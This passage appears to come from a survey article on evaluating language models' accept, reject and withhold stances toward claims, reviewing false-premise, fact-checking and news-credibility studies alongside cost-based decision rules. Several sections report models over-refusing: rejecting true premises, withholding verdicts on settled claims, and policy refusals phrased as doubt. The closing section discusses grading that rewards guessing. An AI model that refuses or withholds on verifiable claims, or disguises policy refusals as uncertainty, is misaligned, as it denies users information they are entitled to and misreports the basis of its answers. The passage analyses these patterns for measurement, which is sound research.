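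The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because $z(0)$ and $z(1)$ are infinite. Three of Zhang and Stadie's four models flagged every fabricated passage, so their discernment has no finite value. The usual correction is to add half a case to each count of acceptances and one case to each total.

A model's lean is not fixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations meant to shift models' response bias and found that they mostly moved the threshold and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. This supports treating the two measures as separate, but it also means that the threshold depends on both the model and the prompt. Dong and colleagues add that the threshold also depends on the examples in a test, so values of $c$ from different tests cannot be compared.

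Some of the apparent lean toward rejection may also be a preference for answering "No". Dong and colleagues rephrased their questions so that "No" meant the opposite, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. This preference accounted for most of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models tested this way. A stance test can check for it by asking whether some claims are true and whether others are false.

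### Disputing premises that are true

Unlike NPR, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested questions with true premises as well as false ones. They compared several methods for making models notice false premises, across four question sets and five model families. Many of these methods first list a question's assumptions and then check each one.

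The methods that did better on questions with false premises tended to do worse on ordinary ones, because they "corrected" true premises. Simply asking the model to answer the question gave the best results on ordinary questions and some of the worst on questions with false premises.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues skipped the listing step. They gave the checker the correct premises and asked whether each was true or false. The table shows some of their results, with discernment and lean calculated from the published rates.

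| Checker and evidence | False premises rejected | True premises rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions about cancer** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash, from memory | 93% | 67% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 69% | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| OLMo 3 7B, four passages | 93% | 91% | 0.11 | 1.42 |
| **Questions built from Wikidata facts** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash, from memory | 92% | 26% | 2.07 | 0.39 |
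| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 94% | 24% | 2.24 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 95% | 56% | 1.50 | 0.89 |

OLMo rejected 93% of the false premises about cancer and 91% of the true ones, so its discernment was close to zero. Gemini, answering from memory, rejected false premises at almost the same rate in the cancer and Wikidata questions, but it rejected true premises about cancer more than twice as often as true premises from Wikidata.

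Gemini rejected more true premises with its reasoning mode on. The share it rejected rose from 67% to 78% for premises about cancer, when it worked from memory, and from 32% to 47% for the Wikidata questions, when it had four passages of evidence.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject premises they cannot prove. This fits the numbers and suggests that the yes-or-no format causes some of the false rejections, since a checker with a third option could answer "cannot determine" when it could not prove a premise. The researchers also acknowledge that their retrieved passages may not have contained what the checker needed, so the open models might do better with a good search tool.

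How much this matters to users depends on how often their questions contain false premises. The researchers read 100 real questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and judged that about 13% did. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and weighted the two averages accordingly:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T,$$

where $V_F$ is the average score on questions with false premises and $V_T$ the average on ordinary questions. Asking the model directly then came out best. At these weights, a method must gain nearly seven points on false-premise questions for every point it loses on ordinary ones just to break even. If a quarter of questions had false premises, as in one of the natural collections they used, three points would be enough. The estimate of 13% rests on a small sample, and people who ask about cancer may well start from false premises more often. The weighting also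 treats both errors as equally harmful, which they need not be.

### Doubting entertainment news

A model's false rejection rate can differ between topics. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on real articles from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news labelled real or fake. It compared 1,421 entertainment stories with 379 "hard news" stories, such as a report on the toxicology findings after the musician Prince died. The models saw only the text and had to answer "real" or "fake".

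DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 17.5% of the real entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the real hard news stories. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors, and their error rates did not differ meaningfully between the two kinds of story, so genre alone does not explain the gap.

Gossip is often written in a breathless style, which might be why some models call it fake. Lai tested this by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 entertainment stories as hard news. DeepSeek called five stories fake before the rewriting and five after, although not the same five. GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 after. Style therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, but the test is weak because the rewriting also shortened the stories by about 40% and may have removed details that made them believable.

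Lai coded the reasons models gave for 85 wrong rejections. In 29 the reason was that a claim about someone's private life was impossible to verify, in 21 it was that entertainment journalism in general is untrustworthy, and in six it was both. She coded these cases alone and calls the categories exploratory. The first group is the most relevant to a three-way test. If a model calls a story fake because nobody could verify it, that reason supports "cannot determine", and the two-way format may have turned doubt into denial.

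Telling the model that it was an expert fact-checker of entertainment news helped DeepSeek but not GPT-5.2. Lai first reran the original prompt on DeepSeek's 249 wrong rejections, and 94 changed to "real". The expert prompt then corrected 77 of the other 155. Some of those 77 might also have changed on another run of the original prompt, so the true benefit is probably smaller. Running the original prompt a third time on the same 155 stories would show how much smaller.

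Lai also gave DeepSeek 347 fake entertainment stories, to check whether the expert prompt had simply made it more lenient. It identified 51.3% of them as fake with the original prompt and 53.9% with the expert one, a difference well within chance. Despite its false rejections, DeepSeek leaned towards accepting entertainment stories. With the original prompt, it accepted 82.5% of real ones and 48.7% of fake ones, which gives a discernment of only 0.97 and a lean of −0.45. It denied many true stories because it was poor at telling them from fakes. Making it more trusting would reduce its false rejections but let through even more fakes.

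Lai reports no results for fake hard news, so we cannot tell from the comparison between genres whether DeepSeek sets a higher threshold for gossip or is just worse at judging it.

### Teaching a model to spot persuasion

If a claim is too new for anyone to have checked, a model might still judge it by the persuasive techniques it uses. But the model could learn to distrust persuasive language wherever it appears, including in true claims. The same could happen to people. The game Bad News teaches players the tricks of misinformation, but a reanalysis in *Re-examining the bad news game* found that in all but two cases the game made players more sceptical without making them better at separating true news from false.

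Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used a language model to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They then wrote a briefing on how common each group is and which groups tend to appear together. They also included a separate reminder that using a persuasion tactic does not by itself make a claim false.

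The test had 240 false claims, all written by GPT-4o, and 40 true ones, about events after October 2023. The training data of GPT-4o-mini, the first model tested, ended that month. The model played the part of 50 different American adults and rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7. Discernment was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. It is measured in rating points, so it can't be compared with $d'$.

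For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims was 0.77 points with no briefing, 1.00 with the reminder alone, 1.61 with the tactics alone and 2.06 with both. The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false ones from 3.25 to 2.63.

Gemini 2.5 Flash responded differently. On claims for which it reported having no factual basis, learning the tactics without the reminder halved the gap between its average ratings of true and false claims, from 0.88 to 0.44. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96.

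With the tactics alone, Gemini marked down only the true claims, so the drop was more than a general increase in suspicion, which would have lowered its marks for false claims too. Guo and colleagues suggest that the reminder works by stopping the model from treating persuasive wording as a sign of falsehood. This is plausible, since accurate news also quotes authorities and reports frightening events.

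The benefit of the reminder is less clear for GPT-4o-mini. Its AUC rose from 0.68 without a briefing to about 0.81 or 0.82 with the tactics, whether or not the reminder was included. The reminder widened the gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims but hardly changed how well it ranked them. For Gemini, AUC and the rating gap ranked the briefings in the same order, so both measures show that the tactics alone hurt performance and that it recovered with the reminder.

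Both results call for caution. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so a model could have learned to recognise machine-written text. The narrow margins of error measure variation between 50 personas played by one model, not how much the results would change with a different set of 40 true claims.

Guo and colleagues then gave the same briefings to 749 American adults, each of whom rated 20 of the claims. The full briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.39$). The gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics participants called unfamiliar, and by 0.04 points for familiar topics. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but participants reported their familiarity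 only after the briefing, so the briefing might have affected those reports.

People's average rating of their belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 under all five briefings, including the one that taught the tactics without the reminder. The harm seen in Gemini did not appear in people. However, only 85% of those assigned to learn the tactics finished the study, compared with 92% of the others, and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

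## Verification failure and unsupported verdicts

Models produce verification failures when they withhold verdicts too often and unsupported verdicts when they withhold them too rarely. Among the invented models, C has 74 verification failures and two unsupported verdicts, while A has 16 verification failures and 40 unsupported verdicts. An instruction to withhold more readily would probably help A and make C worse, so it helps to find the cause of each error before trying to correct it.

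### Where a verification failure begins

If an assistant answers "I can't determine that" to the claim that Bissau is in Congo, the stance table records the same error whatever the cause. The assistant may never have learned where Bissau is. It may have had a search tool and not used it, or its search may have found only pages about Congo. It may have had an atlas entry available and thought it insufficient, or its developer may have told it to avoid questions about territory.

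| Stage | What goes wrong | Log or control that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has no search tool and never learned the fact. | Put the settling passage in the prompt. The model now gives the right verdict. |
| No search | The model has a search tool but doesn't use it. | The log of tool calls is empty. |
| Failed retrieval | The search misses the passage, or the software drops it before the model sees it. | Compare the search results with the text of the final prompt. |
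| Evidence not accepted | The model has the passage and still withholds. | The final prompt contains the passage. |
| Verdict overruled | The model gives a verdict, and a later check in the software replaces it. | Save the verdict before and after the check. |
| Policy refusal | A rule about the subject stops the model, and its reply sounds like doubt. | Ask about a matching claim on a harmless subject. |

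Supplying the passage by hand is probably the most useful of these controls, because it needs no access to the system's logs. If the model then gives the right verdict, the problem is in its knowledge or its search. If it still withholds a verdict, more searching won't help.

Policy refusals are easy to miss. The coding rule given earlier records open refusals separately, but a refusal worded as "I can't verify claims about vote totals" sounds like a judgment about the evidence. To check, a tester could give the model official results pages for an election and a song contest, then ask about one number from each. A model that answers correctly about the song contest but withholds a verdict on the election is probably following a policy.

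### Evidence found but not used

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, saved the output of each stage of a fact-checking system to see where it lost verdicts. They used 293 claims from *FEVER*, *AVeriTeC* and *FEVER 2.0*, a sequel to *FEVER* with claims written to be difficult. A program searched a collection of texts and passed up to eight passages to Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The model gave a verdict, and the program replaced it with "not enough information" if it failed any of a set of fixed rules.

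In one condition, the collections held only evidence that the datasets' annotators had used, so a single search retrieved all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the datasets label supported or refuted, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

| Why the answer was "not enough information" | Claims |
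|---|---|
| **The model withheld a verdict** | **15** |
| It did not infer that one stated property excludes another | 5 |
| It did not resolve an unusual wording | 2 |
| It did not treat a satirical or fabricated origin as refuting the claim | 4 |
| It did not take an arithmetic or evaluative step | 4 |
| **A rule replaced the model's verdict** | **18** |
| The verdict contradicted the model's own reasoning | 5 |
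| The verdict was right, but the model had marked no passage as sufficient for it | 3 |
| A check on who said what blocked the verdict | 8 |
| The model declared a conflict without evidence on both sides | 2 |

Some of the 15 withheld verdicts are defensible. One passage calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film, and the dataset treats this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. But a film can be both, just as Shakira could have two citizenships, so withholding a verdict arguably follows *FEVER*'s own strict rule better than the label does. The arithmetic failures are clearer errors, because checking a percentage only required dividing two numbers the model had been given.

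Anyone who saw only the final answers would mistake the 18 overruled verdicts for excessive caution in the model. The most damaging rule searched for words such as "said" and "declared", then checked whether the evidence showed who had made the statement. It blocked a correct verdict on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

Switching the rules off would restore the model's original verdicts, but only ten of these 18 were right. In five other cases, the model's verdict was "supported" even though its reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted. One of these was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. Without the rule, the system would have falsely accepted all five. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that the program could have recovered the right verdict each time from the model's assessments of the individual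 passages.

The team also gave ten models the same sets of passages. After the rules had run, every model had withheld a verdict on some claims labelled supported or refuted, at rates from 8% to 38%. The model itself was responsible for 391 of the 476 cases. Larger models did not clearly do better, as the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with 28 withheld verdicts and the 9-billion-parameter one with 17. Nobody checked whether the passages contained the full evidence, so withholding may have been right in some cases.

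When the system had to search all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages, more of its errors involved missing evidence. With the small collections, the model had all the reference evidence in 56 of the 62 errors on claims with such evidence. With the large ones, it had the evidence in only 20 of 90 such errors. In 37 others, a page that the annotators had cited was missing from the archive, and in 28 the search missed evidence that was there. These counts include both wrong and withheld verdicts. For the web claims, they show only whether the model received the right page, not whether it received the right passage.

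Letting the model choose its own searches did not clearly improve accuracy. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the version that did this was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the version with a single search (95% interval for the difference −5.2 to +2.1), and it made about nine model calls per claim instead of roughly one.

The main results come from one small model, and the team had used the 293 claims while developing the system. Anthropic's Claude proposed the finer categories in the table, and no independent annotator confirmed them. The split between 15 withheld and 18 overruled verdicts is more reliable because it comes directly from the saved replies.

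### Search produces more verdicts, right and wrong

A system that withholds verdicts because it lacks knowledge should improve when it can search. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) tested this on news stories that language models had written from prompts with deliberate errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final. The researchers split the stories into single claims and checked each one by hand. GPT-4o then judged 697 claims from its own stories, first without search results and then with up to five Google results per claim.

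With search, the share of claims that GPT-4o did not assess fell from 45% to 16%, and the share it assessed wrongly rose from 4.7% to 13%. It gave 203 more verdicts in total, with 144 more right ones and 59 more wrong ones. The separate results for true and false claims are less encouraging:

| GPT-4o's answer | 165 true claims, from memory | 165 true claims, with search | 532 false claims, from memory | 532 false claims, with search |
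|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong verdict | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Search improved GPT-4o's results on false claims, although it also led to more false acceptances. On true claims, it made every figure worse. The false rejection rate rose from 2% to 15%, and GPT-4o withheld a verdict more often. The overall result looks good mainly because three-quarters of the claims were false.

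Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results and 27 to faulty reasoning. In the remaining ten, the search had found nothing. The model should have withheld a verdict in such cases, but it gave one on 74 of the 114 claims without results. The prompt introduced a list of search snippets that was then left empty, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4o treated the empty list as evidence that the claim was false. That guess is usually right in a set where most claims are false, but on unverifiable claims it would produce unsupported rejections.

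Some of the unassessed claims may not be verification failures. The researchers labelled every claim correct or wrong, but the stories included invented local events, such as a free rave in a Massachusetts town, which sources would be unlikely to confirm or deny. Answering from memory, GPT-4o failed to give a properly reasoned right verdict on 80% of claims from local stories, compared with 39% from national ones. Local facts are scarcer in training data, which would explain part of this gap, but it is also sensible to withhold a verdict on an undocumented rave. A third label for such claims would have separated the two explanations.

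### When caution counts as accuracy

In a much larger test, *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 5,000 claims in 47 languages. Professional fact-checkers had rated each claim true or false. The models had no web access. For most prompts, human annotators coded each reply as "true", "false" or "other", using "other" for replies that hedged or gave no clear verdict.

The study reports three measures. The certainty rate is the share of claims on which a model gives a verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right. Abstention-friendly accuracy is the share of all claims on which the model is either right or gives no verdict.

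Larger models tended to give fewer verdicts and get more of them right. GPT-4o gave verdicts on fewer than 40% of claims, and up to 89% of those verdicts were right. Llama-2 7B, a small open model, gave verdicts on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of those verdicts were right. That is hardly better than always answering "false", which would be right for 59% of the full set.

Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate themselves. The comparison depends on treating the certainty rate as a measure of confidence, but a model may give few verdicts because its developer trained it to be careful with political or medical claims, rather than because it is unsure. The pattern also did not hold for every model. OpenAI's o1-preview gave verdicts on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those.

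For a three-way test, abstention-friendly accuracy is the most troublesome of the measures. Fact-checkers had settled every claim in the set, so every withheld verdict was a verification failure, yet this measure counts it as a success. The published rates for Portuguese claims show how much difference this makes:

| Model, per 100 Portuguese claims | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No clear verdict | Abstention-friendly accuracy |
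|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 22 | about 5 | 73 | about 95% |
| Llama-2 7B | about 52 | about 30 | 18 | about 70% |

GPT-4 does far better in the last column, but it left nearly three-quarters of the claims unresolved. It is probably still the better choice for someone whose main concern is avoiding false verdicts. By the same measure, model C would score 98% on the 200 verifiable claims of the invented test, against 88% for A and 86.5% for B, and all 74 of its verification failures would count in its favour.

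The figure of 73 is somewhat too high as a count of withheld verdicts, because the annotators put "probably true" under "other", but it counts as a hedged acceptance under the coding rule given earlier. The models are also several generations old.

Verification failures were also more common for claims from poorer countries. On 1,000 claims each from richer and poorer countries (the "Global North" and "Global South"), most larger models had certainty rates 22% to 28% lower, in relative terms, for the Global South. The drop was about 12% for the two smallest Llama models. A single worldwide rate would hide that the more accurate models leave more questions open for users in poorer countries. Repeating the test with the fact-checker's article in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge.

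### Accepting or rejecting what the evidence leaves open

Suppose a rumour spreads that a town's water is contaminated, and no test results exist yet. A model that confirms the rumour may cause a run on bottled water, while one that denies it may lead people to drink something harmful. The invented model B gives fewer unsupported verdicts than A, 28 against 40, but 26 of B's are rejections. B would therefore almost never confirm the rumour, but would deny it about a quarter of the time. Reporting only the totals would hide this difference and make B look like a slightly better version of A.

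Text on the right subject seems to encourage unsupported verdicts even when it doesn't settle the claim. In the small collections that Pavlíček and colleagues used, 39 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" had no passage on their subject, and the system got only one wrong. The other 26 had passages that belonged to a closely related claim, and it got 15 wrong. When the system searched all of Wikipedia, it had access to pages on the subject of every claim. It then correctly withheld a verdict on only 14 of the 65 claims, down from 49, and nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

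This comparison may overcount unsupported verdicts, because *FEVER*'s annotators may have overlooked evidence that the system found. The researchers did not check whether this happened. Overlooked evidence is a harder explanation to apply to the small collections, since those passages were few and came from the annotators themselves.

For a model without any search, there is also a theoretical limit. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, ask what a model should do with the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" If the study exists, the model should report its conclusion. If nobody by that name ever wrote one, it should withhold. Let $q$ be the question, $\pi$ the model's probability of each reply and $\epsilon$ the tolerated rate of error. To behave well in both cases, the model would need

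$$\pi(\text{right answer} \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(\text{withhold} \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

The two replies are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, meeting both requirements would push the sum above 1, so they are incompatible.

In the proof, the model stays the same while the world changes. In practice, a study that exists often leaves traces in the training data, and a model can learn to respond to them. The argument therefore applies best to things too obscure or recent to have left traces, and the remedy for those is to look them up.

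Mason and Anand also asked four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones concerned invented people, fictional diseases, made-up citations and future events. The models answered correctly or properly withheld an answer 75.8% of the time. This figure combines mistakes on answerable questions with made-up answers to unanswerable ones, which a three-way test should separate. Depending on how the errors were split, the models could have made up answers to nearly half of the unanswerable questions or to none of them.

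The models' self-reported confidence was misleading. Its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. Reported confidence tended to be higher when the models were making something up.

Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words, worked better, with an AUC of 0.757. Checking the 30% of answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy to 90.2%. Checking the longest answers instead gave 87.6%, and random checks would have given at most about 83%. Entropy is little help with invented citations, though, because the models produced these more fluently than real ones. A firm "I don't know" also has low entropy, so the signal should weaken as models get better at withholding answers.

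The questions were open-ended, so the results don't separate acceptance from rejection. A made-up summary of Dr. Yamamoto's study is close to an unsupported acceptance because it presupposes that the study exists. Repeating the test with claims, such as "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study found that mitochondrial decay is reversible", would show how often models reject such findings instead.

### Unverifiable claims can unsettle true ones

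Unverifiable claims may also affect a model's verdicts on other claims. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models whether true statements were true, false or neither. They then asked again after first giving the models 100 "neither" statements as beliefs to go along with. One version used statements about invented things, such as the city of Staakess, and another used statements about well-known fiction, such as SpongeBob's home, Bikini Bottom.

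The study gives the changed verdicts as a share of all the true statements tested, including those that the models hadn't accepted to begin with. As a share of the statements they had accepted, the losses are larger:

| Subject of the true statements | Acceptances lost after invented statements | Acceptances lost after fictional statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 59% | 43% |
| Medicines | 66% | 60% |
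| Words | 53% | 45% |

Relative to what the models accepted at first, the losses no longer make cities look the least stable of the three subjects, as they do in the original figures. Invented statements cause larger losses than fictional ones on either calculation, by a wide margin for cities. Dies and colleagues attribute this difference to familiarity, and report the same ordering when they retrain probes on the models' internal values.

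It is less clear how much of the loss comes from unverifiable content. The prompting test did not include a version with 100 ordinary true statements before the question, and any long preamble might change small models' answers. The study also counts "false" and "neither" together as "not true", so it doesn't show whether a model that stopped accepting a true statement denied it or withheld a verdict. Until someone repeats the test with both problems fixed, it is safer to put each claim in a stance test in a fresh conversation, so that the third row cannot affect the other two.

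### Measuring selective withholding

A model that withholds often will have few unsupported verdicts whether or not it can recognise an unverifiable claim. To check for recognition, a tester can compare how often the model withholds on the two kinds of claim:

$$S = W_U - W_V,$$

where $W_U$ is the share of unverifiable claims on which the model answers "cannot determine" and $W_V$ the share of verifiable ones. A model that always withholds has an $S$ of zero, as does one that never does or that withholds at random. A perfect model scores 100 percentage points. The invented models come out as follows:

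| Invented model | Withholds on unverifiable claims | Withholds on verifiable claims | Selective withholding, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 8% | 52 points |
| B | 72% | 12.5% | 59.5 points |
| C | 98% | 37% | 61 points |

C has the highest score but still withholds a verdict on 37% of the claims that the evidence settles. Because the score is the difference between two rates, C's near-perfect record on unverifiable claims makes up for its many verification failures. A model that withheld on 61% of unverifiable claims and on no verifiable ones would also score 61, but it would behave very differently in use, giving unsupported verdicts on 39% of unverifiable claims.

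The wide gap between C's thresholds for accepting and rejecting may explain its results. Nearly all the unverifiable claims fall into that gap, but so do many true and false claims for which C has only moderate evidence. Moving the thresholds closer together would reduce verification failures but add unsupported verdicts. Reducing both would require better evidence or better use of the evidence C already has. Rerunning C's 74 verification failures, with the passage that settles each claim added to the prompt, would show which of these is needed.

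The ranking is unreliable because, with 100 unverifiable and 200 verifiable claims, each score has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points. The 1.5-point gap between B and C is too small to show a real difference, and even A's lower score could be due to chance.

Differences between real conditions can be much larger. For the Wikipedia claims in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the system searching the small collections withheld a verdict on 49 of 65 unverifiable claims and 11 of 128 verifiable ones, which gives an $S$ of about 67 points. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it withheld on only 14 of the 65, so $S$ can't have been above 22 points, however often it withheld on the verifiable claims. Its accuracy on the verifiable claims was 101 of 128 in both conditions, so a test without unverifiable claims would have shown no difference between them.

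## When withholding is the right answer

The invented model C could reduce its 74 verification failures by giving verdicts on weaker evidence, but some of the extra verdicts would be wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with no verdict.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the model's probability that a claim is true. Suppose that false acceptance costs $a$, false rejection costs $r$, withholding costs $w$ and a right verdict costs nothing. The expected costs of the three stances are

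$$\text{accept: } (1-p)\,a, \qquad \text{reject: } p\,r, \qquad \text{withhold: } w.$$

Accepting is cheaper than withholding when $(1-p)a < w$, and rejecting is cheaper than withholding when $pr < w$. Solving each for $p$ gives the rule:

$$\text{accept if } p > 1-\frac{w}{a}, \qquad \text{reject if } p < \frac{w}{r}, \qquad \text{withhold in between.}$$

There is a range in between only if $w/r$ is below $1 - w/a$, which rearranges to

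$$w < \frac{ar}{a+r}.$$

If withholding costs more than this, it is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

Suppose the claim is that two medicines are safe to take together. Accepting it wrongly could injure the patient, so $a = 4$. Rejecting it wrongly leaves the patient without a useful medicine, so $r = 2$. Withholding means a call to the pharmacist, so $w = 1$. The model should then accept the claim if its probability of being true is above 0.75, reject it if the probability is below 0.5, and withhold in between.

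If the pharmacist is hard to reach and $w$ rises to 1.5, the threshold for accepting falls to 0.625 and the threshold for rejecting rises to 0.75. The thresholds have crossed, so no value of $p$ makes withholding best. This happens whenever $w$ is above $8/6$, or about 1.33. The model should then accept when $p$ is above two-thirds, the point where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss, and reject when $p$ is below it.

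| $p$ | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Best stance if $w = 1$ | Best stance if $w = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Withhold | Reject |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Withhold | Accept |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | Accept | Accept |

Under the higher penalty for withholding, a model should reject a claim with a 0.6 probability of being true, even though it is more likely true than false. A bias towards rejection, which signal detection theory measures, can therefore be the right policy for some users.

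### Three-way decisions and the reject option

Yao's model of three-way decisions is a more general form of this rule. *CATWAY* (2026) describes the model as giving each of the three actions one loss if an object belongs to a set and another if it does not, for six losses in all. The rule above sets two of them to zero and uses the same $w$ for true and false claims.

The cost of withholding may well differ between the two. Leaving a true flood warning unconfirmed could do more harm than leaving a false one undenied. If withholding costs $w_T$ on a true claim and $w_F$ on a false one, the same comparison of expected costs gives

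$$\text{accept if } p > \frac{a-w_F}{a-w_F+w_T}, \qquad \text{reject if } p < \frac{w_F}{r-w_T+w_F}.$$

With $a = 4$, $r = 2$, $w_T = 1$ and $w_F = 0.5$, the range for withholding widens from 0.5–0.75 to about 0.33–0.78.

*CATWAY* applies the approach to a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The confidence estimate describes the language model and the losses describe the operator's priorities, so an operator can change the priorities without changing the estimate. A stance test benefits from the same separation, because one model may serve both a newsroom and a pharmacy, with different losses in each. *Three-way Decisions with Evaluative Linguistic Expressions* (2023) notes that the three regions reduce to two when one is empty, as happened to the third option above when $w$ rose to 1.5.

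An older version comes from pattern recognition, where a classifier may decline to classify an example. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's 1970 rule for two classes. The rule chooses the positive class if its probability is above $1-c$, the negative class if that probability is below $c$, and neither in between. This is the cost rule with $a = r = 1$ and $w = c$, so declining is useful only if $c$ is below 0.5. The literature calls declining to classify an example "rejection", but in a stance test it corresponds to withholding.

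The rule depends on accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors. Suppose a model assigns $p = 0.9$ to claims of which only 65% are true. With $a = 4$ and $w = 1$, the rule accepts them, for an average loss of 1.4, compared with 1 for withholding. Language models make such errors, and Mason and Anand even found that confidence was inversely related to accuracy.

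*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) goes further and calls the exact probabilities that the rule requires impossible to obtain in practice. This overstates the difficulty because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, a classifier only has to determine which side of a threshold the probability falls on. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A tester can also avoid using the reported probabilities by trying different pairs of cut-offs on a separate set of labelled claims and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost.

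### Gaining truth and avoiding error

The philosophers W. K. Clifford and William James disagreed about the same trade-off. Clifford held that people should suspend judgement rather than believe on insufficient evidence. James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that knowing the truth and avoiding error are "two separable laws". Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. In the cost rule, Clifford's view corresponds to a $w$ of almost zero. The threshold for accepting then approaches 1 and the threshold for rejecting approaches 0, so almost every claim falls between them.

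James calls suspending judgement the wise attitude where nothing urgent depends on a question, as with most theories about nature. He contrasts this with a court, which has to decide on the best evidence available at the time. He also describes "forced options", in which waiting has the same result as deciding against. A man who puts off a marriage proposal indefinitely loses the match just as if he had decided not to propose. For a forced option, $w_T = r$ and $w_F = 0$ in the notation above, so withholding and rejecting have the same expected loss at every value of $p$.

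Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, makes James's idea exact. A person gains a fixed amount $G$ for each true belief, loses $L$ for each false one and scores nothing where she has no belief. (Easwaran's own letters are $R$ and $W$.) Believing a claim then has the higher expected score when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

This too is a case of the cost rule. Compared with a true belief, no belief is worse by $G$ and a false belief is worse by $G + L$, so $w = G$ and $a = r = G + L$. Withholding is therefore sometimes best if and only if $G < L$. Easwaran reaches a matching result by another route. If $G$ were larger than $L$, a coherent person would always have to believe either a claim or its denial. He finds this so strange that he stipulates that $G$ is no larger than $L$.

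A model that applies a threshold to each claim separately can look inconsistent. Suppose it accepts claims above 0.75 and gives each of three independent facts a probability of 0.9. It should accept each fact on its own but withhold on a claim that combines them, because the probability that all three are true is only about 0.73. Easwaran accepts this kind of result, since on his account a coherent person need not believe everything that follows from two or more of her beliefs combined. A tester should therefore not count this pattern as a reasoning error.

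### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading language models makes withholding irrational. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the cost rule this means $a = r = w = 1$, and withholding can be best only if $w$ is below 0.5. The paper's proof also covers open questions. "I don't know" always earns nothing, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so the best guess always has a higher expected score.

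Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing a made-up detail. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so the researchers expect models to keep guessing even after later training meant to stop it.

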